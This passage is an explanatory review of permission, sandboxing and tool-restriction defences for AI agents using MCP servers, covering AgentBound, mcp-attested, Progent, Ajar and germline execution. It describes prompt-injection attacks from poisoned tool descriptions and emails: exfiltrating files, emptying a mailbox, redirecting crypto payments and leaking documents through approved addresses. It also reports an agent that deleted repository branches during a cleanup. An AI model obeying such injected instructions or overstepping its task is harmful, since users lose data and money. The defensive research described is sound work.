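The researchers started with 23 papers on what people use agents for. They kept the 11 that dealt with technical matters and extracted 16 uses, such as route planning and legal drafting. They then broke each use down into technical actions and matched each action to the nearest Android permission. An agent that drafts legal documents, for example, needs access to the internet and stored files.

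Since MCP servers mostly run on desktop computers, the researchers compared the result with the permission system in macOS. They dropped permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors, and merged precise and approximate location into one permission. They also added permissions for managing processes, using the clipboard and handling environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts and often include secret keys.

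The finished vocabulary has 18 entries. Three cover reading, writing and deleting files; four cover environment variables, commands and other processes; and three cover network connections. The rest cover location, notifications, the clipboard, and devices such as the camera and the screen.

The researchers checked their permission vocabulary for gaps by generating manifests for 296 servers twice, once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's full list. Android's list produced many extra permissions, such as reading text messages, but each appeared in fewer than 2% of the servers. The phone-related ones came from servers that control a connected phone by running a command on the desktop, and the shorter vocabulary already covers running commands. The researchers call their vocabulary complete for existing servers but concede that a future server might need a permission it lacks.

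### Documenting a codebase

The paper's running example is an agent that writes documentation for a codebase. The agent uses a file server to read the code and save the result, and a fetch server to look up further documentation on the web. The file server's manifest lists permission to read and write files, and the fetch server's manifest lists permission for outgoing network access. Each manifest also has a short description in plain English.

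These permissions are too general to protect much, so AgentBound prompts the user to narrow them when the agent first runs. The user lets the file server read the code folder and write to the README file, and names the web address that the fetch server may contact. If the agent requests something the manifest doesn't cover, such as an environment variable, AgentBound stops the run. A developer whose server contacts only one address can put it in the manifest in advance. Folders that change from one run to the next need the user's consent each time.

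Suppose an attacker poisons a tool description with instructions to blank every file the model reads and send the contents to the attacker's site. The model may well follow them, but the file server can't write to the code folder and the fetch server can't reach the attacker's site, so the code is neither lost nor leaked. The attacker could still blank the README, because the file server needs write access to it for the job.

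### Inside the container

AgentBound runs each server in a Docker container that starts with no privileges. The folders the user approved appear inside it as read-only or writable, and the server receives only the approved environment variables. A startup script installs the server's package from npm or PyPI, looks up the IP addresses of the approved sites, and then sets firewall rules that block all other traffic.

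The order of these steps leaves a security gap. A package can run code during installation, when the network is still open and Docker has normally already attached the user's folders. A malicious package could therefore send files out before the firewall takes effect. Bühler and colleagues list the PyPI and Node.js runtimes among the components they have to trust, but they don't discuss this case.

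The firewall also allows more than the user approved, because the user approves a web address but the rules work on IP addresses. The server can therefore reach any other page or site at the same IP address. The prototype is less finished for other kinds of access. Access to cameras and microphones is all or nothing, and finer control of the clipboard, location and notifications would need a trusted companion program on the user's computer.

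AgentBound adds very little delay once a server is running. Common operations, such as reading a file or fetching a web page, took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on macOS and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Debian Linux. Starting a server took roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds longer, depending on the server and the system. The startup figures exclude the time the container spends downloading and installing the package before the server runs.

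### Generating manifests automatically

Thousands of servers have no manifest, and their developers may not want to write one. AgentBound therefore includes an agent that generates them. A small model (GPT-5 mini) reads the server's code and documentation five times, drafting a list of permissions with a reason for each every time. A larger model (GPT-5) merges the drafts into one manifest. The software rejects any permission that isn't in the vocabulary. Generating both sets of manifests cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest.

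The 296 servers were among the 300 with the most GitHub stars in the PulseMCP directory. According to the generated manifests, 83.1% need outgoing network access, 79.6% need to read environment variables and 74.1% need to read files. So at least 57% need both file and network access, which is enough to leak a file. Users can learn very little about a server's safety from a manifest that lists both, so most of the protection has to come from narrowing those permissions.

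The researchers sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' maintainers and asked whether each was correct and complete. Seventeen maintainers accepted the manifest, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and about 71 never replied. The researchers' main result, that 80.9% of the manifests were correct, matches 17 acceptances out of 21 verdicts. That is a small sample, and the maintainers who replied may not be typical.

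Some of the objections were useful. One maintainer pointed out that the server only called web services and had no reason to read files. Another wanted the server to have access only to the environment variables it uses, a limit AgentBound would apply at run time. Others suggested separating required permissions from optional ones, so that a cautious user could grant fewer.

No maintainer reported a missing permission, and the researchers count this as 100% recall, meaning that the generator left nothing out, but their own check casts doubt on that. Two of the authors spent eight hours each writing manifests by hand for 48 of the same 96 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no entries, or 96.4%, and matched completely for 28 servers. The paper counts 23 of the 29 disagreements as permissions that the generator missed. That split is uncertain, because the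 paper also reports a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96, which imply that needless permissions outnumbered missing ones. Easy entries also inflate the 96.4%, since few servers need a camera or a microphone and every such "no" counts as agreement.

A developer who reviews a generated manifest should look hardest for unnecessary permissions to delete, because they widen what a malicious server can request without causing a visible failure. A missing permission is easier to notice because the server fails until someone adds it.

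Tools can also produce permission lists without a language model. The tool in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) applies fixed rules to a server's Python code and tool descriptions. It looks for signs of risky capabilities, such as running commands, and recommends container settings to match.

### Which attacks got through

The researchers tested AgentBound on a server they wrote to steal an SSH key, on four servers from a public collection of MCP attacks, and on ten from a set of deliberately vulnerable servers built for security training.

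| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| The researchers' own server, which steals an SSH key | Blocked |
| A maps server and a weather server that switch to a different web host | Both blocked |
| A time server whose description redirects cryptocurrency payments | Not blocked |
| A WeChat server open to SQL injection (database commands hidden in ordinary input) | Not blocked |
| Two poisoned tool descriptions | Both blocked |
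| A tool description that turns malicious after three calls | Blocked |
| Three prompt injections | One blocked |
| Three flaws in the servers' own code | Two blocked |
| A server combining several attacks | Blocked in part |

The SSH test shows the file and network limits working separately. When only network access was blocked, the server read the key but could not send it. Adding file restrictions stopped it from reading the key.

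AgentBound stopped the attacks in eight of the 14 public test servers, stopped some in a ninth and failed against the other five. The researchers conclude that it prevents every attack that targets system resources and exceeds the server's permissions. Blocking such attacks is close to the definition of a sandbox, so the failures are more informative.

The time server is the most troubling of them because it could carry out its attack with an empty manifest. Its description contains an instruction for the model to send cryptocurrency through an address the attacker chose whenever the user makes a payment with a different, benign server. That server has permission to make payments, so it makes this one as requested. The time server itself accesses nothing that requires permission.

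The test conditions were also favourable. The researchers wrote the manifests by hand for their own server and the ten training servers, and generated those for the other four from the servers' original, benign versions. A tester who knew the purpose of the experiment then approved the permissions. An ordinary user who approves access to a whole home folder to dismiss a dialog would get much less protection, and the study doesn't measure how often that would happen.

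### Misuse within granted permissions

Bühler and colleagues state that AgentBound cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions it has granted. The Postmark theft was such an attack, since it needed no more access than a legitimate mail server has. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests, this kind of confinement stopped all 71 malicious variants that contacted an unapproved host but none of the 20 that sent data to an approved one.

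Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, trace the problem to permissions that describe an action without specifying its effects. Permission to send mail, for example, doesn't specify which mail or who may receive it. They propose that users authorise effects, such as which data may leave and who may receive it, for one task at a time. Their survey of 55 systems lists two gaps in AgentBound: the lack of effect descriptions and "version drift", where a tool changes after someone has approved it. Under their scheme, each description of a tool's effects would specify the version it covers, and software would refuse to apply it to any other version.

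This would address the Postmark case in principle, since the user would have authorised a message to named recipients. But it requires an accurate description of everything a tool does, and an honest signer. Wei and Xiong offer a design and some proofs but have not measured it in use. They also warn that people may not understand what they are approving. They argue that on mobile phones, people's understanding of permission requests collapsed well before they stopped paying attention. AgentBound borrows its permissions from Android and could easily have the same problem, particularly where it asks for fresh consent on every run.

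### Permissions for single tools and skills

AgentBound gives each server one set of permissions, which covers all of its tools even though they may need different access. It does not control which of those tools the agent may call.

In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for tools that can access files outside their stated purpose. In Anthropic's Git MCP server, a tool for adding files to a repository accepted files from outside it. A second tool, which shows recent changes, would then return those files' contents, including any passwords or keys. The maintainers have since fixed this flaw.

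For each suspect tool, the researchers used a language model to infer which folders the tool should need, and placed a fake credential outside them. They then tested the tool and counted a case only if the attack succeeded without a sandbox, the tool's normal job worked inside one, and the attack failed inside the same sandbox. They confirmed 150 cases. These show that narrow file limits can stop such leaks without breaking a tool, but not how often they would, because a case in which the sandbox failed would not have counted.

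Huang and colleagues propose that each tool's entry in a server's catalogue state which files the tool may read and write, so the host can show these limits to the user and enforce them. They did not measure how accurate their inferred limits were, and they say someone would need to review them before use.

Skills pose a different problem, because their instructions can influence the model before it calls any tool. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each skill an Android-style manifest that covers what it may load into the model's context and what it may do. In tests, this cut the success rate of attacks that blended in with a skill's normal instructions from 35.3% to 20.7%, and of more obvious attacks from 36.7% to 18.0%. This is an improvement, but about half of the previously successful attacks still worked.

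*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University (Ntousakis, 2026), describes a system in which the developer or an administrator labels each tool by hand. The labels record whether the tool reads or writes confidential data and which files, hosts and programs it needs. A gateway then blocks calls that would mix public and private data in forbidden ways. Ntousakis assumes that the tools are not malicious, names manual labelling as the main limitation, and suggests inferring the labels from code as future work.

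### Deriving a tool's effects from its code

Another group at Brown has built a prototype that works from the code. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, illustrate the need for it with a tool described only as writing some text to a file. The tool also sends the length of the text to a metrics service over the network, and even that might be an unwelcome leak if the text is a company's private code.

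Their system begins with static analysis, which examines a program without running it and considers every way it could execute. The analysis finds each point where the tool can affect the outside world and summarizes the results in a synopsis. For the file tool, the synopsis records that the user's text can influence a file write and a network transmission. An AgentBound manifest would list file writing and network access as separate permissions, without connecting the user's text to the network.

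Static analysis can't determine where the tool will write, because the model supplies the file path only when it calls the tool. Under a rule such as "write only in the project folder", static analysis alone would have to reject every call, including harmless ones. The tool's developer therefore wraps each such operation in a small sandbox that checks the actual path or network address at run time. A second analysis confirms that the developer has wrapped every operation and that the code cannot alter the rules before they reach the sandbox.

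Before each call, the user's client compares the tool's synopsis with the user's policy. It then either refuses the call or sends it with rules that apply only to that call. If the policy forbids network access while the agent handles private code, the client rejects the file tool until its developer removes the metrics report or sandboxes it too.

One of the group's three test scenarios shows the advantage of setting rules for each call. A developer asks the agent to copy a settings file into a project and later to publish the project on GitHub. Publishing the file is fine if it contains harmless settings but not if it contains an API key. A sandbox with one fixed policy treats both cases alike. The Brown system can hide the file from the publishing tool, so the agent can still publish the rest of the project.

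Each of the three scenarios had one version the system should allow and one it should block, for six cases in total. Adam and colleagues recorded sessions with two small Claude models and replayed them under four setups. The combined system handled all six cases correctly, and static analysis alone handled five. Anthropic's sandbox runtime with a fixed policy got three right. The setup with no protection also got three right, because it allowed everything.

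The test is only a demonstration, because it covers six cases that the system's designers chose. It also assumed that a correct policy already existed for every request, whereas in practice a person or another language model would have to work out what the user wants to allow. A fixed sandbox would compare better against policies that weren't tailored to each call.

The Brown system relies less than AgentBound on what developers declare, but it requires them to edit their tools, while AgentBound runs existing servers unchanged. Even with a false manifest, a server under AgentBound cannot get more permissions than the user approves. In the Brown system, a remote server would also have to prove that it is running the same program that the analysis examined, and the prototype doesn't yet check this.

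Even then, the Brown system would probably not have caught the Postmark theft. The legitimate and malicious versions both send email text to the same domain, so their synopses would look alike, and the sandbox checks only the domain. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that their network rules cannot distinguish reading a social media post from publishing one.

The prototype also works only on tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make this kind of analysis reliable. Bühler and colleagues cite a survey in which 93.3% of MCP servers were written in JavaScript or Python. The Brown researchers expect sound analysis of those languages to be much harder and to reject more legitimate calls.

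## Limiting which Gmail tools an agent may call

AgentBound limits what a server's process can do, but the agent can still call every tool the server offers. The software company Enclawed faced this problem when it wanted its agent to use the MCP servers that Google runs for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. A sandbox on the user's machine cannot restrict Google's servers, and an ordinary connection gives the model every tool Google lists. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes the company's solution, mcp-attested, which checks each call in the host before it goes out.

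### A closed list of tools

Before the agent can use the Gmail server, someone records the server's address and a list of permitted tools in the host. Enclawed's list covers reading and drafting, with tools such as "search_threads" and "create_draft". The host refuses any other tool, even if the server advertises it and the model tries to call it.

Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction to empty the mailbox, and the model obeys:

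1. The model asks to call "delete_everything" on the Gmail server.
2. The host looks up the server's address. If nobody had recorded it, the call would end here.
3. The host compares the tool's name with the list. Only an exact match counts.
4. The name is not on the list, so the host refuses the call and records the refusal in an audit log.
5. Google never receives the request.

Metere's destructive tool is hypothetical. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* describes nine tools, which search and read mail, list and create drafts, and manage labels. None of them sends or deletes anything. For now, the list of allowed tools mainly keeps the agent from changing labels, but it would also block a deletion tool if Google added one later.

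### Signed clearance assertions

A tool list does not determine whether a server should receive sensitive data at all, so mcp-attested uses a *clearance assertion*, a small signed file that the server publishes at a fixed web address. The file identifies the server and its publisher and gives the level of sensitivity the server is cleared for. The default scale has six levels, starting with public and internal, but a hospital can use a scale with levels for patient data. The host keeps its own list of trusted signing keys and the levels each key may be used to certify, and it can lock that list at startup.

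The host makes these checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. The file exists, is well formed and describes an MCP server.
2. It carries a signature from a key that the host trusts and that has not expired.
3. The host allows that key to vouch for the claimed level.
4. The signature matches the file's contents.
5. The level is at least as high as the connection requires.
6. If the file names particular web hosts, the server is running on one of them.

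The third check stops a publisher trusted only with internal data from declaring its server fit for more sensitive data. The last check stops an attacker from copying a valid file to another site. A server has to pass every check, so their order changes only the recorded reason for a refusal, although Metere calls the order relevant to security. Enclawed's strict version refuses a server that fails, while its open version gives a warning and lets the host decide whether to continue.

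A clearance assertion shows that a trusted signer vouched for a server, but it isn't evidence about the server's code. Google doesn't publish one, so for Gmail the host skips these checks and relies on a signed description of the connection that comes with Enclawed's own software. The tool list therefore provides most of the protection for Gmail, the case that prompted the work. Metere proposes the assertion as an optional addition to MCP, and it will be useful only if other publishers adopt it.

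The audit log records connections that the host accepted, refused or warned about, and tools that it refused. Each entry is cryptographically linked to the one before, so an auditor can detect a later deletion or change. No entry names a tool that the host allowed, so an investigator would need another log to find out how an agent misused one.

### Tests by the company that ships it

Metere's evaluation is Enclawed's own, and the company ships mcp-attested in its products. All 48 tests in the main suite passed. In the adversarial ones, the host refused 31 disguised tool names and 12 invalid assertions, and accepted the two permitted names and two valid assertions. A small language model, Llama 3.2, then generated 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list of permitted tools, along with 14,378 forged assertions. The host refused them all, and no refused call reached the network.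 In a trial with Google's live Gmail server, mcp-attested also worked as intended.

The large numbers add little evidence, because the host accepts only exact names and would have refused any 27,025 other strings. As Metere points out, a model also can't forge a signature without the key. The tests confirm that the code follows its rules, but they can't show whether an operator will choose a sensible list. The handwritten attacks were more informative because they exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which did not properly tie an assertion to the site that served it.

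Metere acknowledges that the system does not stop an approved server from misbehaving within its permitted tools, or inspect the data that passes through them. The clearance covers a whole server, so it can't separate a harmless search tool from a sensitive sending tool. An assertion also has no expiry date of its own, and a stolen signing key cannot be revoked online.

### Long, changing and overly broad tool lists

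Gmail's nine tools are easy to review, unlike the 90 or more that GitHub's official server had in 2025. Hosts that year commonly switched on new tools automatically. A closed list prevents this, but someone has to review each new tool before the agent can use it. The list does not help if the server changes what an approved tool does and keeps the name. Metere leaves such changes to separate monitoring software.

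Agentic AI Foundation's *Three Key Operational Patterns You Need to Prevent MCP Horror Stories* (2026) shows how an agent can do damage without an attacker. Cecilia Liu, a product manager at Docker, described a developer who connected an approved GitHub integration, asked the agent to clean up a repository and let it run without asking for confirmation. The agent merged proposed changes, deleted branches and closed issues, all of which it had permission to do. A shorter tool list could have prevented most of this. But one lost branch existed only on the developer's computer, so the agent presumably deleted it there, and restricting GitHub's tools would not have saved it. Liu recommends using both a sandbox and a gateway that controls the tools.

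Limiting which tools an agent may call does little when one tool can do almost anything. A database server might offer a single tool that runs any command in SQL, the standard database language. An agent allowed to use it can look up one customer or delete every customer record, and blocking the tool makes the server useless. The operator can instead have software inspect each command, or give the server a read-only database login.

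Shell commands raise the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written their own standing permission for shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because it can run any program.

### What a token allows

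To read someone's Gmail, an agent also needs access to the account. Remote MCP servers can handle this with OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access without sharing a password. The application receives an access token whose *scopes* define what the application may do.

*Authorization* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, describes how a client gets an access token. The client first contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses the request and should name the scopes the client needs, such as "files:read". The client then requests a token with those scopes from an authorization server, which asks the user to approve. The token is valid only for the MCP server it was issued for.

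If the agent later tries to write a file, the server should refuse with an "insufficient_scope" error that includes the missing scope. The client can then ask the user for a new token, which is called step-up authorization. The new request includes the old scopes as well as the new one, so a token's permissions tend to grow during a long task.

Under the MCP specification, authorization is optional for servers, and local servers should take credentials from their environment instead. If a server doesn't name the scopes it needs, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to be minimal, but the server's operator decides what to include.

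A Gmail token can allow more than the tools do. Google's setup page tells users to grant two scopes, one for reading mail and one called "gmail.compose", which Google's *GmailScopes* defines as "Manage drafts and send emails." The token therefore permits sending, although none of the nine tools can send. Someone who stole the token could try to use it directly with Gmail, where the host's tool list has no effect. If Google added a sending tool, existing tokens would probably already cover it.

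### One email under three limits

Suppose a user asks the agent to draft a reply to Ariel, but a hidden instruction in the email thread tells the agent to address it to a stranger. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists the recipients' addresses, a subject and a body as arguments of "create_draft", so software can check the recipient before the call goes out. The table compares this check with a tool list and a token scope.

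| Limit | Who enforces it | Draft to Ariel | Draft to a stranger | Sending an email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool list that includes "create_draft" | The host | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| A token with "gmail.compose" | Google | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A rule that drafts may go only to Ariel | Software that checks each call | Allowed | Refused | Refused, unless another rule permits it |

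Only the rule on arguments distinguishes the two drafts. It doesn't check the body, so the agent could still put private information into a draft to Ariel. It also applies to the call as it leaves the host, so it would have missed the extra recipient that the fake Postmark server added afterward.

### Rules written for each task

Ariel is the right recipient for this task but may not be for the next one, and writing new rules by hand for every request would be tedious. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

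In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post on Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, which would require a new permission to send email.

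Progent adopts new rules automatically only if the old rules already allowed every call the new ones allow. If *A(P)* is the set of all calls that a set of rules *P* allows, the new rules *P′* must satisfy *A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, checks this for all possible arguments. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*. The injected instruction can still lead the model to propose the new permission, but the model can't grant it.

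Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many of its legitimate tasks as before. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones.

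These runs approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee about shrinking permissions did not contribute to the headline results. Those came from the quality of the rules the model wrote. Even rules written at the start and never updated cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded, though people checking a benchmark are probably more careful than users with work to finish. GPT-4o is also an old model. Against the newer Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

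*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent to relax its rules. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but the attacker's request still reaches whoever approves expanded permissions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken approval can give the agent too much access. They also exclude attacks that need no extra permissions, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring one valid product over another.

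### Permissions that no attack happened to use

A benchmark counts an attack as failed if the agent ignores the injected instruction, even when the defence would have allowed the harmful call. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures the harmful calls that a defence permits but the agent doesn't make. In one task, an agent must read a landlord's notice and raise a standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An instruction planted in the notice tells the agent to redirect the user's Spotify payment to an attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a list of allowed tools can't permit one and block the other.

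Ajar tests a defence by giving it many calls that a task doesn't need and recording which ones it would allow. Each needless call has a weight, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment. The leakage score is the total weight of the needless calls allowed, divided by the total weight of those presented. A defence that refuses everything scores 0, so Ajar also reports the share of necessary calls that the defence allows.

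Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including Progent and Claude Code's auto mode, on AgentDojo's 97 legitimate tasks. Two of them had leakage scores within 0.009 of each other, but the slightly stricter one completed 37 percentage points more of the tasks, so strict permissions don't have to make an agent less useful. The scores also changed when a different model made the decisions, and even when the researchers repeated the same questions, which is a drawback of relying on a language model to decide what a task needs.

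Other systems tie permissions to the task in different ways. *TraceGrant* (2026) links each action to an unfinished part of the task, evidence for its important arguments and a remaining budget. *ActGov* (2026) separates permission to use a tool from permission to use it with a particular argument, and its rules can depend on where the argument came from.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes two more systems. AgenTRIM narrows the available tools at each step, and PAuth derives limits from the wording of the user's request. Those limits can be too wide if the request is ambiguous or someone has manipulated it. The review also notes that researchers have no agreed way to compare such systems, and argues that tests should measure wrongly refused calls and the burden on users as well as attacks stopped.

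### How carefully people read approval prompts

Step-up authorization and Progent's expansions both rely on someone making a good decision when asked. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't accept everything, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, the paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

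Some prompts also give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

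Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether setting rules in advance protects users better than answering prompts. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

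The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that approved each action. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. They then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

Compared with automated review, people did better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. Yan's automated reviewer blocked 14.5 points more overreach than the group with rules, so people who approved each action did slightly better than the reviewer. In Anthropic's study, auto mode did far better than people. Session length may explain part of this difference, because Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts and had less time to lose focus. Overreach was also more common in Yan's study, making up more than a third of the actions participants saw, whereas Anthropic's testers had to catch a single dangerous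 command among routine ones.

If fatigue is the main problem, asking less often should help. Only 6% of Progent's rule updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Coding tools often cut prompts by remembering earlier approvals, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. The researchers conclude from 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners that prompts should make clear whether an action can be undone. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, so that the agent doesn't make a slightly different version of the same request.

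Anthropic has gone further and replaced most prompts with its automated reviewer. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. The safety organisation Apollo Research tested the reviewer on synthetic examples designed to find its weaknesses. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

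## A signed tool that leaks data to an approved address

The Postmark theft succeeded because the stolen email left through an address the server had to contact anyway. In November 2026, Aun and colleagues studied this weakness in a controlled experiment. They wrote tools that carry a valid signature and do their advertised job, but also pass on data that the recipient is not allowed to see. They measured how often existing defences stopped the leaks, and built a defence of their own.

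The attacker in the experiment is the tool's publisher, or someone who has slipped code into the publisher's release. The host accepts only releases whose signature matches a key it already has. Every malicious release passes this check because the signature covers the whole release, including the hidden code. Similarly, signed releases of the compression library xz contained a backdoor in 2024.

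### Two ways to leak

Suppose a company's agent uses a tool that reads scanned documents through an outside text-recognition (OCR) service. The company has labelled a salary sheet "hr" and an invoice "finance", and has cleared the service for finance documents only.

Hidden code can carry data over between calls. A local server usually runs for the whole session, so one process receives the data from every call. When the agent gives the server the salary sheet for one task, the hidden code keeps a copy in memory. When the agent later requests the text of the invoice, the code adds the salary sheet to the request it sends to the OCR service. That service is on the allowlist, so the request goes through, and the agent still gets the invoice text.

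Hidden code can also mix data within one call. Suppose the agent asks the tool to annotate the invoice and supplies the salary sheet for reference. The agent is allowed to read both documents, but the OCR service is allowed to receive only the invoice. The hidden code copies the salary sheet into the request to the OCR service. Starting a fresh process for each call would clear earlier documents from memory, but it would not prevent this leak, because the tool holds both documents at once.

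### Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic

Aun and colleagues tested their tools against MCPGuard-Dynamic, which Meta open-sourced in May 2026. It limits the files an MCP server may open, the programs it may run and the addresses it may contact. Its strongest settings use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that these programs are isolated from the process they monitor, so they are harder for a compromised agent to tamper with.

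In the test session, an agent made six calls to summarise HR and board documents, send an invoice to the OCR service and post a summary of a press release on a public blog. One malicious tool opened a direct connection to an unlisted address. Another carried documents over from earlier calls, and a third added files that the server was allowed to read but the call did not need. Each tool ran three times under each of MCPGuard-Dynamic's seven configurations.

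The four configurations with eBPF blocked the direct connection every time. The other two tools leaked through the OCR service in every trial under all seven configurations, including one that reapplied the policy for each call. Reapplying the policy does not clear the server's memory, which still held the earlier documents. Aun and colleagues do not consider this a bug, since MCPGuard-Dynamic controls where a process may send data and does not guarantee control over which data it sends.

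To test more than their own handwritten attacks, the researchers had a language model write hidden routines for a note-reading tool. They kept the 91 variants that still gave the correct output and leaked data without any defenses in place. A destination allowlist stopped the 71 that contacted an attacker's address, but missed the 20 mentioned earlier that sent data to an approved address. The overall block rate of 78% means little because it depends on the mix of attacks the researchers generated. An attacker who expects an allowlist would choose an approved address.

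### Disposable copies of the tool

The researchers' defence, *germline execution*, controls which data hidden code can reach instead of trying to find the code. A "germline" process loads the tool but never receives user data. For each call, the system makes disposable copies of this process and gives each copy only the data its destination may see. The copies have no network access, so a trusted program called the broker handles all their requests.

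The call to annotate the invoice works like this:

1. When someone installs the tool, the host checks the signature and starts the germline process, which loads the code and runs its setup routines.
2. When the agent makes the call, the broker compares the documents' labels with the clearances of the agent and the tool's declared destinations. It doesn't read the documents. The OCR service may receive only the invoice and the agent may receive both documents, so the call needs two copies.
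3. Before making each copy, the broker checks that the germline process has no open connection or shared memory that could pass data between copies. If it finds one, it refuses to run the tool.
4. The first copy receives the invoice and an empty document in place of the salary sheet. The broker delivers its request to the OCR service, records the request and the reply, and then destroys the copy.
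5. The second copy receives both documents, but the broker never delivers its requests to the OCR service. If a request matches the first copy's, the broker supplies the recorded reply. Otherwise, it supplies a placeholder and records the mismatch.
6. The second copy returns the annotated invoice to the agent, labelled as containing both HR and finance data. The broker then destroys this copy too.

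The hidden code runs in both copies, but the first has no salary sheet to leak and the second cannot reach the OCR service. The carry-over attack also fails, because the copy that handles the invoice has never held the salary sheet.

Some legitimate tools need to keep information between calls, such as a login session. The broker stores this information in separate compartments by clearance, so a copy of the tool that serves the OCR service cannot read what a copy with HR data has saved. A tool that keeps this information only in its own memory loses it after every call, so the developer would have to change the tool.

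The broker sets the number of copies based on the destinations declared in advance. Making the OCR copy only when the tool tried to contact the service would use fewer resources, but hidden code could then leak a secret through whether it made contact. In a test of that design, the OCR service recovered a full 64-bit secret at one bit per call, but it obtained no information about the secret under germline execution.

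### Results of the attack tests

For the main test, Aun and colleagues wrote 52 malicious releases of five MCP servers, which handled documents, databases, web pages, code checks and email. Some stayed dormant at first or waited for a particular phrase in a document. Others hid confidential data in a reply, so that the agent itself would forward it. The researchers put random marker strings in the confidential documents and recorded everything that reached the test destinations. They ran 51 attack cases three times under each defence.

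Some defences use reply labels, which record how sensitive a tool's reply is so that other software can stop the agent from forwarding it to the wrong place. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that control how information flows through agents, use such labels.

| Defence | Runs with a leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check | 114 (74.5%) |
| Signature check and reply labels | 108 (70.6%) |
| Signature check, reply labels and sandbox with allowlist | 51 (33.3%) |
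| Signature check, reply labels, sandbox and a fresh process for each call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Germline execution with all the data in one copy | 9 (5.9%) |
| Full germline execution | 0 |

Reply labels made a difference in only six runs, in which the agent itself had forwarded protected text. They stopped none of the leaks by the tools' own code. Combining the sandbox with a fresh process for each call cut leaks from 51 to 15. The added step was simple but slow, taking roughly 100 to 290 milliseconds per call.

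Germline execution took 10 to 49 milliseconds when a call needed only one copy, which was the case for 31 of the 33 calls in the harmless test session. A call that needed three copies took 97 milliseconds, about as long as starting a fresh process. The system ran four official MCP servers without changes to their code. In 780 calls, their output was the same as without protection, except for the current time reported by a clock tool.

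The zero in the table means that the researchers found no marker where it should not have been. They searched for markers in plain text and several common encodings, so they could have missed a leak in a less common form. They also wrote the attacks themselves or generated them with a model. The claim that germline execution stops every such leak therefore rests mainly on a mathematical proof.

### The noninterference theorem

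The proof establishes *noninterference*, the property that what a recipient sees does not depend on data it may not see. Let *Q(d)* be the sequence of requests that a destination *d* receives during one call. Aun and colleagues prove that, for any signed release:

*Q(d) = F(m, X(d), s(d), t, r(d))*

Here *F* is a function fixed by the release's code, and the requests depend on only five inputs:

- *m* is the public information about the call, such as the tool's name and its arguments.
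- *X(d)* is the content of the documents that *d* may see.
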